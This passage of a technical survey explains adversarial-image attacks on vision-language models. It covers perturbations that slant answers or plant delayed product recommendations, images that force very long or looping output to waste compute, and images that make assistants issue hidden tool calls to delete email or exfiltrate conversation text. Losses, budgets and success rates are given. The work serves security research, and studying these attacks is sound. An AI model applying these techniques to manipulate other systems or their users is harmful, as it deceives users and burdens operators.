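Prompt Matching uses an image to make the model respond as it would to a written instruction, so it can't produce the behavior the attacker wants if the model ignores or refuses that instruction. This limitation led to attacks that change the slant of an answer.

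### Changing the slant of a relevant answer

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes images that make the model answer the user's question about the picture, but in a style or with an opinion that the attacker chose. This is meant to avoid the suspicion that an unrelated answer, such as an advertisement, would raise. In one example, LLaVA interprets the same share-price chart optimistically or pessimistically, depending on the perturbation.

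The method takes its target answers from a separate model, GPT-4. For each of 15 photographs, GPT-4 wrote 100 questions a user might ask, then answered them under an explicit instruction, such as to be positive or to write in Spanish. The researchers used 40 per cent of these pairs to train a perturbation with ordinary PGD, at a budget of 32/255, and the rest to test it. Every training answer describes the actual picture, so the easiest way to lower the loss on all of them is to leave the content of the model's answers alone and give them the trait the training answers share, such as a positive tone or the use of Spanish.

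The experiments tested twelve attacker aims on three VLMs, and the table shows six of those aims. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that met the aim under three conditions: a clean image, a clean image with a written instruction, and the adversarial image alone.

| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
| Negative tone | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
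| Answer in Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Republican slant | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Include an advertisement | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Include a chosen web address | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

The image often worked better than the written instruction, which Prompt Matching could hardly achieve. LLaVA almost never answered in Spanish when told to, but did so for 21 per cent of questions with the image. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training LLaVA to describe pictures had suppressed some abilities of its underlying language model, and that the image restores them. They describe all twelve results as comparable to written instructions, which is generous. The image meant to make LLaVA's answers negative barely changed their tone, and the models already gave English, formal and neutral answers, three of the other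 aims, most of the time.

ChatGPT rated about 96 per cent of the steered answers relevant to the question and the picture. It rated none relevant when the images came from an earlier attack that trained only on a fixed set of harmful texts. But the budget of 32/255 is rather large. At 16/255, positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44 to 26 per cent.

*Phi*, short for Preference Hijacking, pushes against the model's usual answer as well as towards the wanted one. For each question $q$, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, prepared a target answer $r_t$ and an opposite answer $r_o$, which is typically close to what the model would normally write. The perturbation $h$ minimises

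$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{p(r_t \mid x+h,\, q)}{p(r_t \mid x,\, q)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{p(r_o \mid x+h,\, q)}{p(r_o \mid x,\, q)} \right)$$

averaged over the training examples. The first fraction measures how much likelier the target answer has become than it was with the clean picture, and the second does the same for the opposite answer. The loss falls when the first rises or the second drops. The constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The formula comes from Direct Preference Optimisation, a standard way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers, except that here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

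In one test, the goal was to make LLaVA-1.5 criticise a photograph of a city that it would normally praise. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how fully they did so. Answers averaged 1.06 with the clean picture and 1.02 with a written instruction, so the model did not comply when told to criticise. They scored 1.74 with an image hijack and 4.00 with Phi. Lan and colleagues attribute the image hijack's low score to the ceiling, and the failure of the written instruction supports this explanation. But the comparison used a perturbation budget of 16/255, at which the false-fact attack of Bailey and colleagues had also mostly failed, so the budget may explain part of the gap.

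The method also worked on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, where average scores across six pictures rose from 1.0–1.5 to 3.4–4.1. The effect on LLaVA-1.5 was weak below 16/255, with a score of 2.22 at 8/255. Each of these perturbations was made for one photograph. To make one that works on any photograph, Lan and colleagues trained a visible border on 60 landscapes and put it around 60 others, raising LLaVA's average score from 1.10 to 4.25. That border took up about 44 per cent of the picture. A border 14 pixels wide still scored 3.45 on the same model.

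More recent work has made the chosen message wait for its moment. An image usually stays in a chat for as long as the conversation lasts, so it can affect answers long after the user has moved on to something else. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained images that leave the conversation normal until the user raises a particular topic, such as which shares to buy, and then trigger a prepared recommendation. The attack maximises two terms at once:

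$$\log p(y_a \mid q_a,\, x) \;+\; \log p(y_b \mid c^{(k)},\, q_b,\, x)$$

The first term keeps the model giving a normal answer $y_a$ to an opening question $q_a$, such as where the photograph was taken. The second makes the recommendation $y_b$ likely when the trigger question $q_b$ comes after a conversation $c^{(k)}$. During training, the conversation grows by one turn every five steps, up to eight turns, and then starts again, so that the image does not depend on one particular conversation length.

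With a budget of 8/255, the attack had successes on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 for all four topics tried, including a recommendation for a car that does not exist. It could still work after more than 25 turns on unrelated subjects. Qwen3-VL, the newer of the two Qwen models, was generally harder to attack, and an ordinary attack with one question and one target almost never worked on it beyond the first turn. Schlarmann and Hein point out that an attacker can test images in advance and publish only those that work, so even a moderate success rate is useful.

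### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

That study counted an attack as successful only if the recommendation appeared at the right moment and no trace of it appeared earlier. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) argue that the rest of the field has been much less careful. Papers on universal attacks, in which one image should work with any question, often report success rates of 60 to 80 per cent. Liu and Lao contend that these figures mix cases where the image disturbed the answer with cases where the answer contained what the attacker chose.

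They measured Influence and Precise Injection separately. Influence is how much the answer differs from the one the model gives for the clean picture. A simple program compared the two texts and counted an answer as disturbed if their similarity fell below 0.85. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also judged whether the difference was substantial. Precise Injection means that the attacker's content appears in the answer to the altered picture but not in the answer to the clean one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded it as confirmed (the phrase itself), partial (something of the same kind, such as "account number" for "card number"), weak (a fragment of the theme) or none.

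Liu and Lao first trained an abstract-looking image against a group of two, three or four small VLMs, with one of seven phrases as the target. They used the method from *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025). They then passed the image through AnyAttack, a public network that converts any picture into faint noise, and added the noise to seven ordinary pictures at a budget of 16/255. They asked each model in the group 15 harmless questions, once with each clean picture and once with its altered version, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

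| Model | Disturbed (program) | Disturbed (judge) | Any chosen content | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% | 0.91% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% | 0.95% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2-OPT-2.7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2,205 |
| All | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% | 6,615 |

Only 50 pairs contained any of the attacker's content, and 2 (0.03 per cent) contained the phrase itself. In one of these, the clean picture was a screenshot of Python code, and the altered version led Qwen2.5-VL to report the attacker's web address among the visible text. Disturbance was 88 times as common as delivery by the program's count and 62 times by the judge's. The judge may have missed some deliveries, since it overlooked a few of the partial and weak ones in a check against labels from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even if it missed half of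 all deliveries, the rate would stay below 2 per cent.

Liu and Lao add that delivery works best on documents and screenshots, where the right kind of text already belongs. Both confirmed cases fit that account, but the full set of 50 doesn't, since the rate was nearly the same for the four documents and screenshots (0.77 per cent) as for the three photographs (0.74 per cent).

The size of the gap depends a good deal on the design. AnyAttack's network was trained to make noise from pictures, and its training did nothing to preserve the wording of a phrase. Liu and Lao suspect that the network erases most of the target, but they did not test the first-stage images alone. The low delivery rate therefore applies to this combination of methods and does not show that a universal image fails when given to the model directly.

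The disturbance figures have problems too. Liu and Lao did not compare the attack with random noise of the same strength, which might also change the wording of an answer enough to pass the program's threshold. The zero for BLIP-2 may have arisen because the model sometimes just repeated the question, as an appendix mentions, and would therefore have given the same answer to any picture. Liu and Lao treat the zero as possible evidence of a robust design.

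The criticism also does not quite fit the attack that VisInject borrowed. Rahmatullaev and colleagues counted an attack as successful when Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified the reply as unsafe. The attacker wanted an unsafe reply, so this measures more than disturbance, although it does not require any particular phrase. Their figures would mislead only a reader who took them as the rate at which an image can insert a chosen message.

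The objection does not apply to exact-match results such as those of Bailey and colleagues. A reply that consists only of the attacker's sentence is a confirmed injection by Liu and Lao's own standard, and the unaltered photograph never produced such a reply. The 94 per cent at 4/255 and the 0.03 per cent in VisInject are compatible because the attacks differ. Bailey and colleagues optimised the pixels directly against the one model that would receive them. The models in VisInject received noise from a network that had never computed a gradient for the phrase.

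The objection is stronger for attacks on tone and opinion, because a clean image can get the answer the attacker wanted by chance. Results for these attacks therefore mean little without the rate for clean images. On InstructBLIP, for example, images trained for a negative tone got negative answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for clean images.

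## How can an image make a model generate far more text than it should?

The attacks described so far change the content of an answer. Other attacks make the answer longer, with little regard for its content, so that a single request takes far more time and electricity than usual. The attacker might be a user who wants to overload a company's servers, or someone who puts the image where other people's assistants will load it.

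### Why cost follows length

A VLM processes the picture and the question once, but runs the language model again for every token it writes. In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that energy use and response time rose roughly linearly with the number of tokens in the four VLMs they measured. An attacker who can delay the end token can therefore make a request take more energy and time, until the answer reaches the operator's limit.

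Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, contrast this attack with an ordinary denial-of-service attack, which usually floods a server with requests. Here each request has a normal size and looks harmless, so filters that count requests or measure their size may let it through. The model's answer may also stay correct, in which case a monitor that checks only accuracy will miss the attack. The most similar older attacks use inputs that trigger the slowest case of a search or sorting routine.

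### Sponge examples and NICGSlowDown

In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of attack to the sponge examples of Shumailov and colleagues (2021), which are inputs designed to make a neural network do as much work as possible. In one case study, sponge examples made Microsoft Azure's translator respond about 6,000 times more slowly.

Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so sponge examples for image classifiers are designed to leave few zeros in the network to skip. When Gao, Bai and colleagues adapted the idea to VLMs, they enlarged the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Larger activations are not directly connected to the end token. Gu and colleagues also note that ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, so the defender may have been saving little energy to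 begin with.

NICGSlowDown (2022) attacked small captioning models to make their captions longer. It lowered the scores of the end token and of the tokens the model had written. This works less well on a VLM that samples its tokens, because the next run may produce a different caption, and the attack will have lowered the scores of the wrong tokens.

### The three losses behind verbose images

A verbose image is an adversarial image that makes a VLM generate very long output. Gao, Bai and colleagues compute these images with PGD, applying the losses to the model's output for the current image rather than to a target text.

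The first loss is the average probability of the end token over the $N$ positions in the answer:

$$L_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(\text{end})$$

It covers every position because nobody knows in advance where a randomly sampled answer will stop. Even a small end-token probability limits the answer's length. If that probability were the same at every position, cutting it from 10 to 1 per cent would lengthen the average answer from 10 tokens to 100.

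Lowering $L_1$ alone can stall, because each token depends on the ones before it. After "A red car parked on a street.", the model has little left to add, and the end token stays likely. The other two losses push the model away from its usual wording. One of them, the uncertainty loss, compares the model's probabilities $p_i$ at each position with a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

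$$L_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, U)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and largest when the model puts all its probability on one next token, so minimising it spreads the probability over more tokens.

The token-diversity loss works on the hidden states, the vectors that represent each token inside the language model. Stacked as rows, they form a matrix $G$. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent directions in which the vectors point, and a higher rank means more varied tokens. But rank is a whole number that jumps, so it gives PGD no useful gradient. Gao, Bai and colleagues replace it with the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each direction:

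$$L_3 = -\|G\|_*$$

Suppose an answer has two tokens whose hidden states are vectors of length 1. If both vectors are (1, 0), the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and their sum, the nuclear norm, is 1.41. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2. The loss therefore falls as the vectors' directions spread apart. It also falls if the vectors only get longer, so the nuclear norm is an imperfect measure of diversity.

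The three losses differ greatly in size, and one could drown out the others. At each step $t$, the program therefore rescales the first and third to the size of the second, then divides them by slowly growing numbers:

$$\lambda_1(t) = \frac{|L_2|}{|L_1|} \cdot \frac{1}{10 \ln t - 20}, \qquad \lambda_3(t) = \frac{|L_2|}{|L_3|} \cdot \frac{1}{0.5 \ln t + 1}$$

Between steps 10 and 1,000, the rescaled weight of the end-token loss falls by a factor of about 16 and that of the diversity loss roughly halves. The program also averages each weight with its earlier values to smooth the changes. The published constants cannot be quite what the program used, because they give the end-token loss a negative weight for the first seven steps and require dividing by zero to compute the weight of the uncertainty loss.

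### How much longer the answers became

The test used 1,000 photographs each from MS-COCO and ImageNet. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps with a budget of 8/255. Four VLMs then captioned the pictures, with a limit of 512 tokens per caption. The table gives the average caption length in tokens for MS-COCO.

| Model | Clean | Random noise | Sponge | NICGSlowDown | Verbose image | Increase over clean |
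|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10 | 10 | 66 | 179 | 319 | 32 times |
| BLIP-2 | 9 | 10 | 23 | 104 | 227 | 26 times |
| InstructBLIP | 64 | 63 | 93 | 94 | 140 | 2.2 times |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45 | 45 | 220 | 233 | 321 | 7.1 times |

The paper's main figure for MS-COCO, an increase of 7.87 times, comes from adding up the caption lengths for all four models before dividing, and it describes none of the models well. The two models with the shortest normal captions had the largest ratios, while InstructBLIP's captions only slightly more than doubled in length. The older attacks also worked better than one would expect from the argument against them, since sponge examples made MiniGPT-4's captions nearly five times as long.

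For BLIP-2, the average caption grew from 8.8 to 227 tokens. Time rose from 0.39 to 7.97 seconds and energy from 16 to 322 joules, so each extra token took about 0.035 seconds and 1.4 joules. Time and energy grew about 20 times while length grew 26 times, because some of the work, such as processing the picture, does not depend on caption length. The 322 joules are less than a tenth of a watt-hour, so the harm comes from repeating the attack or from tying up a processor that other people need.

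Generation time and energy use are hard to compare between models. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP use language models of the same size, but MiniGPT-4 took 10.4 seconds to generate 45 tokens, while InstructBLIP took 3.0 seconds to generate 64.

Gao, Bai and colleagues also tested the losses separately and in combination on BLIP-2. The end-token loss alone gave 119 tokens, the uncertainty loss 140 and the diversity loss 104. The uncertainty and diversity losses together gave 177, though neither directly targets the end token, and all three gave 227. Without the decay and smoothing of the loss weights, the same three losses gave only 152 tokens.

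With a small perturbation budget of 2/255, BLIP-2's captions averaged 92 tokens, ten times their normal length. At 4/255 they averaged 141. The fixed-sentence attack of Bailey and colleagues never succeeded at 2/255, but it had to produce one exact string, while this attack only has to make the output longer. Going from 8/255 to 32/255 lengthened the captions by only about a quarter, to 287 tokens, while a standard measure of visible difference more than quadrupled.

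The longer captions were also much less accurate. On MS-COCO, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture rose from 11 to 80 per cent for BLIP, from 12 to 52 per cent for BLIP-2, from 24 to 56 per cent for InstructBLIP and from 19 to 47 per cent for MiniGPT-4. Gao, Bai and colleagues suggest that the invented objects partly explain the captions' length. The length could also explain the invented objects, since a model that has to keep writing about a simple photograph runs out of real things to mention. The uncertainty loss also raises the probability of unlikely words, regardless of the caption's length.

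They also mapped which parts of the picture influenced the caption. The influence was concentrated on the object in the caption for clean pictures, but spread over the whole picture for verbose images. The maps show that this spread occurs alongside longer output, but not that it makes the model write more.

### Making the model repeat itself

A model stuck in a repetitive loop is less likely to stop than one that keeps generating new content. Two methods from 2025 try to cause such loops.

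Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, returned to using a target text. Their method, RECITE, takes the model's normal answer up to the first punctuation mark and repeats either its last word (as in "a field of flowers flowers flowers...") or the whole passage, five times by default. It then adjusts the image to minimise the usual loss on that text. This is fast because the model doesn't have to generate text freely, and takes about 15 seconds per image on the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

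The image only has to start the loop, because each repetition makes the next one more likely. The researchers confirmed this by putting repetitive text directly in the question. With ten repetitions of the last word, all three Qwen models they tested looped every time.

They tested 50 photographs on seven models and counted an image as successful if the output reached 500 tokens. Repeating one word succeeded on 78 to 100 per cent of images, depending on the model, and repeating the passage succeeded on 16 to 72 per cent. Answers averaged 34 to 197 tokens normally and close to the limit of 2,048 under attack. Those attack averages must leave out the failures, because the passage version averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on the smallest Qwen model although only 54 per cent of the images succeeded. Response time rose 31-fold on that model, 55-fold on a LLaVA model and 6-fold on InstructBLIP.

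LingoLoop, from Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LingoLoop Attack*, keeps the end-token loss but applies it unevenly. The researchers ran each model on 10,000 photographs and recorded how likely the end token was after each part of speech. It was much likelier after punctuation than after an adjective, so the loss presses hardest where the model would normally stop:

$$L_{\text{end}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, p_i(\text{end})$$

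The weight $w_i$ depends on the part of speech of the preceding token. A second loss shrinks the hidden states of the output tokens, because Fu and colleagues had noticed that repetitive answers had small, uniform hidden states. Verbose images also lengthen the output, but they do so by making the hidden states large and varied.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an output limit of 1,024 tokens, LingoLoop raised the average caption length on MS-COCO from 67 to 1,020 tokens for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 89 to 798 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 76 to 554 for InternVL3-8B. Verbose images reached 395, 346 and 362 tokens on the same models. Both attacks ran for 300 steps in this comparison, whereas the original test of verbose images used 1,000.

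The part-of-speech weights account for little of this lead. On 100 images, the end-token loss with equal weights, essentially the first loss of verbose images, reached 844 tokens on its own. The part-of-speech weights raised this to 927 and the full method to 1,024, while the full verbose-image attack reached 328. Either the uncertainty and diversity losses hinder the attack on this newer model, or settings chosen for 2023 models work poorly on it.

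LingoLoop's headline figure, an increase of up to 367 times, comes from a different test. Fu and colleagues optimised images under an output limit of 2,048 tokens, then ran them with a limit of about 32,000. Captions on ImageNet averaged 23,055 tokens, against 63 for clean images, so most of the loops continued well past the limit used during optimisation.

The images also lengthened the answers to questions that the attack had not used. Rewordings of "What is shown in this image?" led to answers of 550 to 611 tokens. When the question was unrelated to the picture, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, the answer grew from 10 tokens to 129. The model still named Mercury but kept generating text afterward.

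### Attacks that need less than the weights

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, dropped the need for weights. Their attack sends the model copies of a picture with small random changes and estimates the gradient from the results:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\eta q}\sum_{i=1}^{2q} \mu_i\, L(\delta + \eta \mu_i)$$

Each $\mu_i$ is a pattern of random noise, $\eta$ sets its strength, and the patterns come in opposite pairs. If adding a pattern raises the objective $L$ and subtracting it lowers $L$, the perturbation moves towards that pattern. The objective combines how long the answer is, how unlikely the end token is and how unpredictable the other tokens are. The method can use length directly because it doesn't need to differentiate the objective. It still needs the model's token probabilities, which an interface may not return.

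On MS-COCO, VLMInferSlow lengthened captions by 128 per cent on Flamingo, 72 per cent on BLIP, 76 per cent on GIT and 52 per cent on Florence, an average of 82 per cent. Verbose images, made with full access to the weights, lengthened captions by an average of 92 per cent on the same four models.

*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's finished reply and confines its changes to patches that cover 5 per cent of the picture. The program starts with random patches, keeps those that produce the longest replies, then combines and alters them, much as in selective breeding. A second stage fades the patches towards the original picture for as long as the reply stays long, though they can still be visible up close.

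With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the average reply on MS-COCO grew from about 400 to 938 tokens on Qwen3-VL-8B and from about 240 to 1,022 on InternVL3-8B. LLaVA-1.5's replies grew by less than half. Part of the effect on Qwen3-VL may be due to the test conditions, since the model always output the most likely token, with no controls on repetition. Even with a random search for patches, 63 per cent of Qwen3-VL's replies reached the limit, compared with 96 per cent for the full search.

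Xing and colleagues also attacked three commercial models with at most 500 queries each. Replies grew by 82 per cent on ChatGPT-5, 42 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and took 1.8 to 2.3 times as long. Claude's replies took more than twice as long, so something besides the extra text must have slowed them.

ChronoPatch beat verbose images in seven of eight comparisons, although it had far less information. But the test confined every method to the same small area, and verbose images depend on faint changes across the whole picture. Under that restriction, verbose images lengthened the captions of a BLIP model by 4 per cent. They had lengthened BLIP captions by 125 per cent in the VLMInferSlow tests and multiplied the length by 32 in the original tests. Rankings of these attacks therefore depend heavily on the limits the tester chooses.

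| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attack optimises | Average tokens, clean to attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose images | Weights | Unlikely end token, uncertain and varied tokens | 67 to 395 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) |
| RECITE | Weights | A target text that repeats itself | 63 to 2,023 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, successes only) |
| LingoLoop | Weights | Unlikely end token, small hidden states | 67 to 1,020 (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) |
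| VLMInferSlow | Token probabilities | Length, unlikely end token, uncertain tokens | Up 72% (BLIP) |
| ChronoPatch | Finished replies | Length | About 400 to 938 (Qwen3-VL-8B) |

The limit was 2,048 tokens for RECITE and 1,024 for the other attacks on Qwen models.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often at length, so a long output is not suspicious in itself. Most attacks on these models use text. For example, *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes prompts that induce extremely long reasoning, and treats image attacks as a parallel line of research.

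*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that a single optimised vector, placed among the input embeddings, trapped four text-only reasoning models in endless loops. Replacing the vector with the nearest real tokens consistently cancelled the effect, which is an obstacle for attackers who can only supply text. An image vector does not have to match any token, so a picture might be able to supply a similar vector, although Bailey and colleagues could not get an image close enough to the embedding of a written instruction.

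Few tests have directly measured how far a faint image perturbation can prolong a model's reasoning. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) lists an image attack called Hidden Tail, which was tested on models including MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a VLM trained to reason. The survey gives only one figure for the attack, 1,831, with no separate result for the reasoning model. Some of the commercial models in the ChronoPatch tests can also reason, but the results give only the total length of the reply.

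### Output caps, repetition checks and quotas

Whether a slow reply becomes an outage depends on the system around the model, including its spare capacity, whether requests share a processor, and what happens when an answer comes late, as Gu and colleagues point out. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and a normal request takes 2.6 seconds while an attacked one takes 32.4, as in one of the LingoLoop tests. If 5 per cent of requests carry an attack image, the average rises to 4.1 seconds. A server that was already busy just under 60 per cent of the time could still keep up, but one that was busy 70 per cent of the time would fall further and further behind.

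A cap on output length is the simplest protection, because generation stops at the cap regardless of the image. Fu and colleagues measured how effective LingoLoop remains under different caps, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 100 photographs from MS-COCO.

| Picture and cap | Tokens | Energy (joules) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 68 | 475 | 2.6 |
| Attacked, cap of 256 | 256 | 2,070 | 10.2 |
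| Attacked, cap of 512 | 512 | 3,991 | 17.8 |
| Attacked, cap of 1,024 | 1,024 | 6,926 | 32.4 |
| Attacked, cap of 2,048 | 2,048 | 14,386 | 69.5 |

Halving the cap on output tokens roughly halves the damage, but even at 256 tokens an attacked request uses more than four times the normal energy. A tighter cap would cut off legitimate answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues say that operators usually set a generous limit because answers vary in length, and give the example of two photographs whose captions run to 5 and 43 tokens. A general-purpose assistant needs an even higher limit because users may ask it to transcribe a page. In 2025, Gao, Zhang and colleagues listed output limits for commercial models ranging from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

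Repetition checks target the loops that the strongest attacks produce. One common control, a repetition penalty, lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already used. Fu and colleagues tried penalties of up to 1.15, and LingoLoop still reached the cap every time. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found one reason penalties can fail in RECITE's output, where close variants such as "flower" replaced "flowers" after a penalty lowered its score.

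A stronger penalty of 1.2 shortened ChronoPatch's replies by 45 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 66 per cent on InternVL3. It also changed 94 per cent of replies to clean pictures on Qwen3-VL and 51 per cent on InternVL3, though Xing and colleagues do not say whether the changed replies were worse. A stricter rule, which forbids the model to use any pair of tokens twice, did not stop LingoLoop from reaching the cap. It also lengthened captions for clean pictures from 68 to 207 tokens, because the model had to find roundabout wording.

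The operator can instead stop the model when its recent output becomes too repetitive. Xing and colleagues ended a reply when more than 30 per cent of the four-token sequences in the last 128 tokens were repeats. This shortened attacked replies by 27 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 36 per cent on InternVL3, but it stopped only 29 per cent and 26 per cent of them. The test images were made without these controls in place, so an attacker who knew the rule might do better, for example by using longer loops. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness in a filter for repeated phrases, which caught 68 per cent of LingoLoop's outputs when it searched for three-word phrases but 36 per cent when it searched for seven-word ones. A filter that runs on the finished text also saves no energy, because the model has already generated the whole reply.

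Per-user quotas hinder attackers without the model's weights more than those who have them. Without the weights, making an image takes many queries. VLMInferSlow runs for 500 steps with at least two queries each, and its developers acknowledge that request limits restrict it. With 500 queries per image, ChronoPatch drove 69 per cent of replies to the output limit on Qwen3-VL-8B but only 36 per cent on the 32-billion-parameter version. An attacker with the weights can make the image locally and needs only one query to use it.

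A quota that counts requests hardly limits that second attacker. At a cap of 2,048 tokens, 100 requests a day can consume about 205,000 tokens, compared with 6,800 for 100 ordinary captions. Counting tokens instead fixes this, but it also restricts honest users with long documents. Fu and colleagues point out that an attacker could also spread a few requests over several machines, and that free services cannot use price to discourage attackers. If the picture comes from a third party, a token quota uses up the allowance of the user who innocently asked about it.

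## How can an image make an assistant misuse its tools?

An assistant sends an email or books a flight by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format that other software carries out. An attacker who can craft an image that makes the model write a particular sentence may also be able to craft one that makes it write a particular tool call.

### From text to action

Alibaba Cloud's *Function Calling* documentation for its Qwen models describes how a model uses tools. The application sends the model the user's question and a list of available tools. The model either answers in ordinary language or returns an instruction in JSON, a standard format for structured data, that names a function and its inputs. The application runs the function, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then uses the output to answer the user.

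A program has to find the tool call in the model's output. Model families write their calls differently, so the open-source software described in SGLang's *Tool Parser* has a separate parser for each, and the Qwen parser also covers Qwen3-VL. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes calls that look like a line of Python, a JSON record or a pair of XML tags. The program scans the output as the model produces it, pauses the model when it detects a call, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. In the systems *Imprompter* describes, it also hides the call from the user.

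Even displaying a picture can work as a tool call. Many chat programs accept Markdown, a formatting language in which a web address in the right brackets stands for an image. The user's browser fetches that address automatically. If the address points to an attacker's server and the model has added words from the conversation to the end, the attacker receives those words with the request.

The parser checks the format of a tool call but can't detect why the model wrote it. If an altered image causes the model to write a call, the software therefore runs it with the same permissions as a call the user wanted. The attacker doesn't need the user's password because the assistant is already logged in.

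### Five calls of increasing difficulty

The leak attack of Bailey and colleagues replaced the model's whole reply with a request to an email tool. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) aimed for a less conspicuous attack. Their images were designed to make the model answer the user's question normally and then add a tool call at the end, which the software would run and hide.

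The attacks had five goals. The easiest call deletes all the user's email and has a single one-word argument. The second sends a short greeting to the attacker, and the third sends a longer message with a web link to a university address. The fourth books a flight through a JSON request with five fields and many special characters. These four calls are the same in every conversation. The fifth changes each time because it copies what the user has typed into a Markdown image address, and the model also has to replace spaces and punctuation with the codes that web addresses require.

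### A loss with three parts

For a question $q$, let $y_r$ be the model's normal reply to the unaltered picture and $y_c$ the call. The attack minimises

$$-\log p(y_c \mid x+\delta,\, q,\, y_r) \;-\; \lambda_r \log p(y_r \mid x+\delta,\, q) \;+\; \lambda_i \|\delta\|$$

with the first two terms averaged over the training questions. The first term makes the call likely once the reply is complete. At that point the model would normally write the end token, so the image has to make the start of the call likelier than stopping. The second term keeps the reply close to the normal one. The third penalises the Euclidean length of the perturbation in each colour channel. It takes the place of a fixed budget, so no pixel value has a cap of its own and a larger change is allowed if it lowers the other terms enough.

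The weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_i$ set the trade-off. Fu, Wang and colleagues gave the reply and the call separate loss terms because users accept many wordings of an answer, while a call has to be exact. But in their main experiments they set $\lambda_r$ to 1, so the first two terms, as written, add up to the ordinary loss on the reply and the call together. The separation would then matter only if the program averaged the loss separately over each part's tokens, which the formula does not show.

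Lowering $\lambda_r$ had mixed results in tests on one picture. For questions unrelated to the picture, cutting $\lambda_r$ to 0.1 raised exact success from 78 to 89 per cent for the deletion call and from 56 to 67 per cent for the longer email. The replies became less natural, as measured by the probability the model assigned to them when given the clean picture. Cutting $\lambda_r$ to zero reduced success on the longer email to 36 per cent. The model also began to mention the picture in answers to unrelated questions.

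Allowing a conspicuous perturbation helped much more with the hard calls. Removing the image penalty and increasing the learning rate tenfold raised exact success on the flight booking from 20 to 98 per cent for questions about the picture. The altered picture no longer looked much like the original. Its structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.90 to 0.51, and Fu, Wang and colleagues consider two images hard to tell apart at 0.9 or above. With the same settings, the model wrote a valid leaking address every time, but it copied the user's words exactly for only 20 per cent of those questions. Even with a conspicuous image, it seems easier to make the model follow the format of a call than copy the user's words exactly.

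### How often the calls came out right

The experiments used LLaMA Adapter, an early open VLM, and three base images: the model's logo, a computer-generated picture and a stock photograph. Each attack ran for 12,000 steps of Adam, which took eight to ten hours on one graphics processor. Fu, Wang and colleagues ran every attack three times and reported the best result, because a different random seed could turn a nearly perfect attack into a complete failure. An attacker can also keep the best of several runs, but the reported figures give little indication of how often a single run succeeds.

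GPT-4 wrote 100 training questions that would suit any picture, and another 1,803 came from Alpaca and were unrelated to pictures. The test used 50 new questions about pictures from a volunteer and 64 other Alpaca instructions.

The table gives two success rates, as percentages, for each of the three base images. A syntax match means the software would recognise the call and run it, even if an argument is wrong. An exact match means every argument is also what the attacker specified.

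| What the call does | Syntax, picture questions | Exact, picture questions | Syntax, unrelated questions | Exact, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 98 / 90 / 92 | 98 / 90 / 92 | 78 / 55 / 73 | 78 / 55 / 73 |
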